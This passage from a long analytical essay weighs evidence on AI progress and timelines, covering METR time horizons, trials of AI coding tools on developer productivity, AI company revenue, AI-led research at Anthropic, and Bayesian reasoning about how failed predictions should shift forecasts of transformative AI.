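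Alexander thinks the years since 2020 have supported Cotra's bet on smooth, measurable progress over critics who expected a paradigm shift. He acknowledges that models began to reason at length in 2024, but considers this change too small to count as one. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the same change as the breakthrough that first let language models cope with unfamiliar problems. They agree about what happened, so whether progress has been smooth depends partly on the measure used.

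### Can these measurements support a date?

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa (2026) argues that nobody has yet measured AI progress consistently enough to predict reliable dates for milestones from trend lines. He set out to forecast milestones by linking training computation to ability, but could not do so without strong assumptions, so he audited the public evidence instead.

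In a sample of 62 AI systems released up to August 2026, only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. Companies that keep their models private had mostly stopped releasing enough information to estimate the computation, and METR had not measured any of the 35 downloadable systems. A forecast in the style of biological anchors needs both figures for the same systems, and seven systems are too few to separate the effect of computation from that of better methods.

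Changes to a test can also be mistaken for changes in AI. For the seven systems scored on both the old and new versions of METR's test, each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Anyone who joined old scores to new ones would therefore see progress speed up even if it had not. This doesn't explain METR's own finding of faster growth since 2024, because METR measured both periods with the new version. On that version, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

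Costa also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in his record, or 73%, came from METR, so those 52 may share the same errors. The 73% figure somewhat exaggerates the concentration. METR supplied two horizons, for 50% and 80% success, for each of 26 systems, which would account for all 52 measurements. If each system counted once, METR's share would still be about 58%. Arguments for short timelines rely heavily on METR's trend line.

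The audit is a preprint by one researcher, who chose the systems himself and says they are not a representative sample. He grants that a trend based only on release dates can be useful when figures for computation are missing, and he does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. His criticism makes every predicted date for AGI less certain, including late ones, so a sceptic can't use it to show that AGI is decades away.

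Indexes that combine many benchmarks still have this problem. Pixel Magazine noted in early September that Astra was clearly ahead of every other model on Epoch AI's index. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Two days later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index, on which Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first.

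Progress may also be too uneven for a single trend line to describe. Margondai and colleagues accept that AI has overtaken experts on many well-defined tasks, often within a year or two of being far behind them. When researchers introduced a set of graduate-level science questions in late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model 39%. Within about a year, the best models had passed the specialists. Margondai and colleagues give more weight to results like this, which outsiders have checked, than to companies' self-reported results.

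But people kept large advantages in other areas. In one comparison on AI research problems, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. In a simulated software company, the best agents completed about 30% of the tasks without help. People also learn from much less data and usually have a better idea of when they might be wrong.

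Several of these examples quickly became dated. The simulated company is from 2024, before most of the growth in time horizons. Margondai and colleagues also use ARC-AGI-2 as one of their more durable examples of human superiority on new problems, but their evidence stops at the end of 2025. Nine months later, Astra was beating the human baseline on games that the foundation had designed to be even less familiar. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that the human lead has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

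The paper cites a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. ARC-AGI's games and METR's software tasks would not show an improvement in that figure, so a forecaster who expects AI to take over most jobs needs separate evidence about robots.

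## Effects on work, output and research

There is a gap between AI's performance in tests and its effects on the world. Robots, for example, cannot do housework. Hanania is puzzled that AI has not brought rapid growth or mass job losses. He separates the prediction that AI will get much better very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world, which people often treat as the same claim. He thinks that the people who made the first prediction have clearly been right, but he is still waiting for the second to come true.

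If Hanania is right, the enthusiasts' correct predictions mostly concern a question that does not settle when transformative AI will arrive. The best evidence on AI's effects comes from software development, because AI is especially good at writing code and programmers adopted it early.

### Why adoption may lag behind invention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the term does not imply that AI will matter little. Their disagreement with people who hold short timelines is about how inventions change society and how long that takes.

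A guide to the essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divides the process into four stages. Narayanan illustrates them in a set of slides with AI that writes code:

1. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model that can write code.
2. Companies build it into a usable product, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early users learn what to do with the product, for instance by making simple apps.
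4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt, and in this example software becomes extremely personalised.

A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. The last stage can take the longest because it often requires many people to agree on a change. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of delay are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against mistaking access for use. Nearly a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. This partly weakens their example, because a single product release removed much of the barrier to use.

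They expect slow effects even if AI improves rapidly, so failed claims about AI's limits are hardly evidence against their view. They wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt it. That is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, the years that matter most for a timeline.

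*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2026) applies the argument to jobs. It divides much knowledge work into three stages, which are deciding what to make, carrying out the work, and delivering the result. AI compresses the second stage, but Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone will not automate the other two. They conclude that we can already reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its abilities pass some threshold. Software has few regulatory barriers, so they expect most other professions to be safer still. Radiology is consistent with this so far. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a heavy user of AI, has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction.

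The evidence supports the "hasn't" in their title better than the "won't". Someone who expects mass layoffs can reply that AI has not yet reached the threshold for causing them. Even without mass layoffs, AI may have smaller effects, such as firms hiring fewer beginners.

### METR's trials with programmers

In early 2025 METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. When AI was allowed, developers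 could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Experts underestimated AI's performance on tests in the forecasting contests, but here they greatly overestimated how much it would help at work. The developers still believed that AI had helped them after it had slowed them down, so the result also casts doubt on any study that relies on people's impressions of their own productivity.

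The slowdown is less certain than the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the true effect could have been slight. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects had strict quality standards, and more than half of the developers had never used Cursor. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could still be useful in other settings, and that later models might speed up work in this one.

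Later models probably sped developers up. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial took an estimated 18% less time, and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase in speed. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor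 guide to current tools, but the later trial does not give a reliable figure for their effect.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) instead asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some minor jobs quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the time with AI, but she might not have built it otherwise.

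Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

### How much more software do programmers produce?

Records of actual work avoid the problem of self-deception, but they measure activity more easily than value. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output by the number of merged "pull requests", batches of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed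 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with others at the company in the same month, they attributed a 46% increase to AI. Two other methods gave estimates of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

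Employees with a numerical target can often meet it without achieving much more, for example by splitting their work into more pull requests. But that would have made the typical pull request smaller, and it grew. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues took this as evidence of real work, though they acknowledged that it doesn't show what the added code is worth.

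Much of the extra work fell on code reviewers, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that figure would not reveal slower damage.

This company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. This difference may help explain METR's first result, since its developers were all working on large, mature projects.

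Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process, at whether more code leads to more finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. For developers who used every kind of tool, up to agents that work on their own, the increases were:

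| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

The study also covered four marketplaces for apps and other software. Overall, more new apps were being released, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data cannot show which. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where the benefits could be larger.

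*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports an even larger contrast. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but this raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%. The share of code that AI writes, which Amodei forecast, is therefore a poor measure of how much more work gets done.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model, in which a chain of tasks can go little faster than its slowest part. The model uses the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily AI's output can replace human effort. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, while at high values either can replace the other. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is low enough that more AI output adds little without more human effort.

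A simplified version of the model shows how restrictive that is. Let A be the amount of code that AI helps to write and H the human work of checking and releasing it, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight, which is an invented figure. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles while the human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. A tenfold increase raises output by 26%, and even an unlimited amount of code could not raise it by more than that.

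This gives Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich a mathematical form and explains how AI can improve enormously with little effect on the economy. But the ceiling exists only because H stays fixed. If AI can also check and release the code, the slowest part of the chain speeds up too. The company that He and colleagues studied was already shifting checks from people to machines. The effect on releases has also grown, from about 10% for early tools that only completed a programmer's lines to 30% for the full set. So the weak-link model describes present conditions quite well, but it can't be used to predict how long the human stages will still need people.

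### Profits and revenue

Outside software, many firms have adopted AI without much visible effect on their finances. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is consistent with either a delay between adoption and benefit or AI permanently falling short of expectations. The share could also have stayed flat while gains grew at firms that already had some.

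The companies that sell AI have done much better. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times put it above $40 billion in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) put it at nearly $70 billion, but cited unnamed sources. Anthropic's annualised revenue was over $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

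This growth counts heavily against forecasts that the AI business was about to collapse, such as Zitron's. It is also an answer to Hanania, because customers rarely increase their spending so fast on something useless. But spending doesn't measure how much customers benefit, and some of it may be experimental or wasted. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

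The growth rate of the two companies' revenue is more impressive than its level. Taking the lower figure for OpenAI, their combined annualised revenue is about $105 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would exceed $8 trillion after four years, and the economic effects would be obvious. This is not a forecast, because companies of that size do not normally keep tripling their sales. But revenue that is a small share of the economy today could still be a very large share in the early 2030s.

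### Could the effects arrive late and then quickly?

People with short timelines have a more general reply to Hanania. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but argues that this does not mean AI will behave like earlier technologies. Electric motors did not design better electric motors, but if AI systems take over AI research, each generation could help to build the next one sooner. AI's effects might then be small for years before growing very fast.

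Progress can keep accelerating in this way only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down. Researchers may find the easy improvements first, and an AI that designs experiments in seconds still has to wait for computer chips to run them.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed about three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human in history. After about 20 years of development, Waymo's cars still did not carry passengers on motorways or in snow when the essay appeared, because each stage needed slow trials on real roads. In AI research, a computer can check within minutes whether a program runs, but finding out whether a research idea is any good may take months.

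Narayanan and Kapoor said in their guide that self-improving AI would not overturn their argument, since the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. A model cannot change a hospital's legal liability by redesigning itself. In a footnote, however, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improving AI would make this more likely.

### AI doing AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

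These findings conflict less than they may appear to. If the 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to eliminate half of the work. In practice, people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, which lowers the gain, and Claude helps with the rest, which raises it. So neither the lack of a doubling nor the 26% is much evidence for or against the feedback argument. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more significant, if the ratings are sound.

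An outside test was less favourable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

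Here again, AI handles the middle of the work but fails to judge what would make a good result. Two papers are a very small sample, though. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The "yet" is wise, because models have soon done other things they were said to be unable to do.

In September 2026, the Brazilian business magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. According to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. Even if AI can do this by then, it will still be unclear how much faster research will go.

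### Which effect claims have been settled?

| Claim | Position in October 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tools of early 2025 would cut experienced developers' time per task by 24% to 39% | Becker and colleagues measured a 19% increase | Wrong: too optimistic |
| One software company would double its merged pull requests per engineer within a year | It did so in ten months | Right, by the company's own measure |
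| The world in 2027 will look much like the world in 2025 | Not yet due | Open |
| AI will not cause mass layoffs once it passes a threshold of ability | No deadline | Open |
| AI's transformative effects will take decades | Not yet due | Open |
| AI will take over AI research and make progress much faster | No sustained doubling of pace at Anthropic | Open |

Overall, the settled claims favour neither side. Sceptics were right about how AI tools affected experienced programmers in early 2025, and right that radiologists would keep their jobs. They were wrong about AI companies' sales, which grew faster than even most enthusiasts expected. These results were all possible without AI transforming the economy, but they don't rule out such a transformation in the 2030s.

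The claim about AI research deserves the closest attention because settling it would also affect the claims about layoffs and decades. If AI led well over half of the research at a company like Anthropic and the pace of research still did not double, the feedback argument would look much weaker. A lasting doubling would be strong evidence for the argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor have already said that they would then be more likely to be wrong.

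## How far failed predictions should move a timeline

The unresolved claims about AI's effects may stay unresolved for years, so anyone who wants a timeline now has to rely partly on claims that have already failed. A few worked examples show how badly just counting the failures can mislead.

### Claims of "not within ten years"

A claim that AI will not do something within ten years can fail at any time in that period, but nobody can confirm it until the period ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic makes this claim about 100 milestones, and that AI has a 3% chance each year of reaching each milestone it has not yet reached.

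| Years since the critic made the claims | Failed | Confirmed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 91 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| 10 | 26 | 74 | 0 |

For nine years, the only claims to be settled are the ones that fail. Then the deadline passes and 74 claims come true at once. Someone who judged the critic by the nine failures of the first three years would have concluded that the critic was always wrong, even though most of the critic's claims turned out to be right.

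Those nine failures may still count against the critic, depending on how sure the critic was of each claim. A critic who was 74% sure of each should have expected about nine failures in the first three years. One who was 95% sure should have expected only one or two, so nine would show serious overconfidence. We can't tell which case applies without knowing how many claims the critic made and how confident the critic was in them.

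*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trap in tests of how well AI models forecast. Researchers often ask a model about past events, because they can mark the answers immediately. But if a question can be marked before its deadline, that alone reveals the answer. For example, Queen Elizabeth would have turned 100 in 2026, so if someone in 2025 could already mark a 2021 forecast of whether she would live to 100, the answer had to be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

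Their remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of marking. For the critic with 100 claims, that means ignoring the early failures until the tenth year. A quicker remedy is to keep the open claims in the count, as Dillon did with the Metaculus questions, and compare the number of failures so far with the number the critic's own probabilities implied by that date. Neither remedy works for undated limit claims.

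News coverage makes the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues point out that the news favours events that happen and rarely reports unsurprising ones that don't. For example, news outlets report when a model does something new, but rarely report that AI still can't do a task.

Lists of missed deadlines are biased against the enthusiasts. Imagine ten enthusiasts who forecast the same milestone, each by the end of a different year from 2021 to 2030. At the start of 2026, five forecasts have failed and none has come true, because the earliest deadlines pass first. If the milestone arrives that summer, the other five all come true, but a list of missed deadlines would still show only the five failures. Here too, the remedy is to start from all the forecasts people made, including those still open, or to score the probabilities they gave.

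### One cause behind several results

Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this bias because their organisers fix the questions in advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for the same four AI results. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each result, which shows how strongly it favours the experts.

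| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four ratios multiply to about 65, so if the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

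But multiplying is only valid if each result would have been just as surprising after the others. Suppose a superforecaster gave the MMLU score a low probability largely because she expected language models to improve slowly, which also led her to underestimate the MATH score. After seeing the MATH score, she would have expected faster improvement and given the MMLU score a much higher probability.

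An extreme case with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose both groups think all four results will happen if language models improve quickly, and none will otherwise. The experts give fast improvement a 25% chance and the superforecasters give it 10%. Each result then has a ratio of 2.5, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 39. But the chance of all four results happening together is also 25% for the experts and 10% for the superforecasters, so the correct ratio is still 2.5, and the other three results add no evidence beyond the first.

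The real forecasts allow a similar calculation. If AI could win Olympiad gold only if it also reached the other three scores, the probability of all four results equals the probability of the gold medal, and the ratio is 3.7 instead of 65. The true ratio is probably much closer to 3.7, because progress in language models drove all four results. The published figures give each group's probability only for each result separately, so nobody can calculate the exact ratio from them.

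Even 3.7 may be too favourable to the experts. The Olympiad question asked what year AI would win gold, so it counts as settled only because the medal came early. Looking only at the four AI results also favours the experts, who were no more accurate than the superforecasters across all 38 settled questions.

A forecaster can exploit this kind of dependence. Paleka and colleagues describe someone in 2023 who has to make many forecasts about American politics in 2025. The forecaster picks a winner of the presidential election, though it could go either way, and bases every other answer on that guess. Half the time, this produces a brilliant record. Similarly, someone who assumed in 2022 that language models would improve quickly could now point to dozens of correct predictions that all rest on that one guess.

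### From test scores to arrival dates

Even a complete and accurate count of sceptics' failed predictions would show only that AI has improved at various tasks faster than they expected. Those failures support a shorter timeline only if they are more likely when transformative AI is near than when it is far off.

Suppose someone gives short timelines a 20% chance and long timelines 80%. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that fast progress on benchmarks had a 95% chance if timelines are short and a 60% chance if they are long. If failed predictions matter for timelines only because they show that benchmark progress has been fast, then any number of them can at most make us certain that it has. Fast progress has a likelihood ratio of 95 divided by 60, or about 1.6, so being certain of it raises the probability of short timelines from 20% to 28%.

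Much weaker evidence has nearly the same effect. If the failures were only 3.7 times as probable with fast progress as without it, the probability would rise to 25%. If they were 65 times as probable, it would rise to 28%, the same, after rounding, as if fast progress were certain. Treating dependent results as independent is a serious mistake when comparing forecasters, but it hardly affects the timeline in this example.

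The 60% figure may average two different views among people with long timelines. Some expected AI to keep passing tests without transforming the world, and others expected its progress to stall. The next table splits the 80% between these two views so that the average is still 60%.

| View | Probability before | Chance it gave to fast progress | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI is near | 20% | 95% | 28% |
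| It is far off, but AI will keep passing tests | 50% | 90% | 67% |
| It is far off, and AI will soon get stuck on tests | 30% | 10% | 4% |

Fast progress leaves almost no probability on the view that AI would get stuck. About two-thirds of the probability that view loses goes to the other long-timelines view, that AI will improve rapidly but its effects will be slow, and only a third goes to short timelines. If these numbers are roughly right, failed predictions like LeCun's about the pushed table should mainly make people more confident in sceptics like Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold this second view.

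Failed predictions that AI would get stuck should move someone's timeline much more if their long timeline depended on those predictions. Someone who had given fast progress only a 10% chance under long timelines has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, so their probability of short timelines should rise from 20% to about 70%. For someone who had given it a 90% chance, the probability should rise from 20% to only 21%.

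Defenders of short timelines can object that 60% is a figure chosen with hindsight. Few people who expected transformative AI to take many decades wrote down in 2021 that models would probably be solving research-level mathematics by 2026. Forecasts made beforehand are a better guide, and the experts' average probability for the tournament's four AI results was about 2.5 times the superforecasters'. If the experts stand in for short timelines and the superforecasters for long ones, updating on that ratio would raise 20% to 39%. This is a crude substitution, because the two groups were not sorted by their timelines, but the result suggests that 28% could easily be too low.

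The limit of 1.6 also depends on the assumption that failed claims matter only as signs of fast benchmark progress. That seems reasonable for a claim about cookies or pictures of llamas, but less so for a claim that AI cannot do AI research, because an AI that did such research well could bring transformative AI closer. Evidence of that ability needs its own likelihood ratio, which could be much larger.

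### Demski and Tsvi on what success implies

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a long LessWrong dialogue from July 2025, discusses the missing step from test results to dates. In it, TsviBT challenges the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, who had put the chance of rapidly self-improving AI by about 2030 at roughly 50%. TsviBT puts it at about 1% or less.

Tsvi thinks people with short timelines see AI doing more and more tasks and infer that it will soon do truly novel ones. He asks, "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" In his view, a general mind needs several deep ideas that evolution found through an enormous search and that people haven't found yet. He considers improvement at familiar tasks little evidence that AI companies are about to find them.

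Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level, given that GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school student and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once. Tsvi replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski conceded that this defeats the argument as he had stated it.

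His better reason to expect more progress was that developers had already raised this ceiling twice. With ChatGPT, they began training models on people's ratings of answers, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In 2024, they began rewarding models for reasoning that led to answers a computer could check, which doesn't require a human who can solve the problem. Demski expected more changes of this kind.

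They also disagreed about what to learn from being surprised. Tsvi says that most people concluded from language models that AI is more intelligent than they had expected, but should also have concluded that, as with chess, the tasks it does need less general intelligence than they had thought. Demski accepted a version of this, since he had expected a program that could hold a fluent conversation to understand much more than these models did.

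Both lessons are reasonable, but a surprised person can't attribute the whole surprise to the tasks. If someone was confident in 2020 that only a general mind could do some task, seeing a machine do it should make them think it more likely both that the machine is fairly general and that the task was easier than it looked. How much each probability should rise depends on what they believed beforehand.

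Demski worried that Tsvi's main objection, that models lack real creativity, was a case of moving the goalposts. He compared it to the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. But Tsvi did commit himself to some tests. He predicted that over the next few years, language models probably would not:

- come up with many new mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own
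- do insightful science without help
- match the models of 2025 after training on 300 times less data.

He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less data, which makes the last prediction safer. The mathematics benchmark results do not settle the first prediction, because solving a problem someone else has posed is different from inventing a concept.

Demski compared the trend to water rising exponentially behind a dam. The water was under an inch deep for a long time but is now several feet deep, and he thinks it is sensible to worry about a flood even though nobody knows exactly how high the dam is. Tsvi compared the trend to carriages drawn by one horse, then two, four and eight. Anyone who extended this pattern would predict a horse-drawn carriage that could pull a skyscraper. People did build much more powerful vehicles, but they needed several new technologies.

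Tsvi's analogy is a good reason not to treat a trend as a property of one method. It is a weaker argument for a late date, because vehicles kept improving as new methods replaced old ones. The dispute is over how often large enough new ideas arrive. When Demski worked through the next few years step by step, he counted about one major change in training methods every two years. That left time for only one or two more before AI itself would have to contribute substantially to research. He lowered his estimate to about 30%.

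Another participant compared the debate to a game of whack-a-mole, in which a sceptic names a defect, an enthusiast suggests a fix, and another defect appears. On this view, having fixed many defects is little reassurance that none are left. Demski answered that AI developers can fail and try again as often as they like, so they don't need to foresee every defect. They may not need to fix them all themselves either, if AI becomes good enough at research to help with the rest.

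### Years without transformative AI

Each year without transformative AI is slight evidence for the sceptics and against people who thought it could arrive at any time. This evidence gets less attention because it consists of something not happening.

If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability of four years without it is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the yearly chance is 2%, that probability is 0.98⁴, or 92%. Four years without it therefore favour the 2% view by about 1.4 to 1, which nearly cancels the ratio of 1.6 to 1 in favour of the 10% view from fast benchmark progress. Someone who initially gave the 10% view a 20% probability and applied both ratios would end at only 22%.

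This evidence builds up slowly. Even ten quiet years would favour the 2% view by only about 2.3 to 1. It also counts only against people who expected an early arrival. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected transformative AI around 2032, and gave it a 1% chance in the first year, 2% in the second, 3% in the third and 4% in the fourth. Four quiet years would favour the 2% view over that forecast by only about 1.02 to 1. Musk's forecast for 2025 has failed, but that is little evidence against a forecast for the early 2030s.

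A much longer record of failure goes back to 1956, when AI research began. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), Davidson asked how much that record should lower the chance of AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply. He imagined someone isolated since the field began who learned each year only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet succeeded.

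Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains the model behind his answer. It treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, so each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. The user chooses the estimate for the first year and how quickly failures reduce it.

How far decades of failure should lower the chance of AGI depends heavily on the chance assigned to the first year. Laplace's rule, which gave 1 in 17 for Armstrong and Sotala's failed predictions, starts at one half and, after 64 years of failure, gives 1 in 66 for the next year. If we start instead at 1 in 300 and update in the same way, 64 years of failure lower the chance only to 1 in 364. The failures should therefore greatly change the estimate of someone who expected immediate success, but barely change that of someone who thought from the beginning that AGI would be very difficult.

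Davidson rejected Laplace's starting point because it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the field's first year, which is absurd. He concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 at or below 15%, but cannot justify a probability below 5%. A lower figure must rest on something else, such as a belief that AGI was always going to be extremely hard or that current systems are nowhere near it. His central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

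That estimate deliberately ignored how good AI had become, and Davidson meant it as a starting point to adjust up or down using such evidence. The invented ratio of 1.6 raises his 8% to 12%, while the ratio of 9.5, for someone who had nearly ruled out fast progress, raises it to 45%. The gap again comes from what people with long timelines had expected beforehand.

Around 2030, failed predictions could become stronger evidence against short timelines. Demski gave two reasons for concentrating his forecast in the next few years. First, spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its recent pace much beyond 2028 or 2030, so progress should slow down after that. Second, if that spending had not produced anything extraordinary by then, this would be evidence against the whole approach, especially for people who had expected it to succeed. A person with a short timeline should therefore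 be ready to move to a much later one if 2030 passes without extraordinary results.

### Expecting to change one's mind

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains what is wrong with expecting AI to surprise you again after it has done so repeatedly. He writes about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to predictions of when transformative AI will arrive.

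Carlsmith shows that a rational person can sometimes predict which way new evidence will move them, contrary to what people sometimes say. If you are 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election, and you are about to open a newspaper that will report the result, you should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise. But it can rise by only one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. The two possibilities balance, so your expected confidence after reading the newspaper is still 99%.

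Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. For example, a forecaster might give transformative AI within ten years a 20% chance, and think there is a 50% chance that AI will lead most of the research at a major AI company within two years. She says she would raise her estimate to 50% if that happens and lower it to 10% if it doesn't. Those two estimates average 30%, so she should either move to 30% now or admit that she would not react as strongly as she says.

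Nobody should therefore see more than a one-in-ten chance that their probability for something will ever grow tenfold. Some sceptics put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%. Anyone who does so must be at least 90% sure that no new model, experiment or argument will ever bring them to 1%. Likewise, an enthusiast who is 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive within ten years should see at most a one-in-five chance that they will ever fall to 50%.

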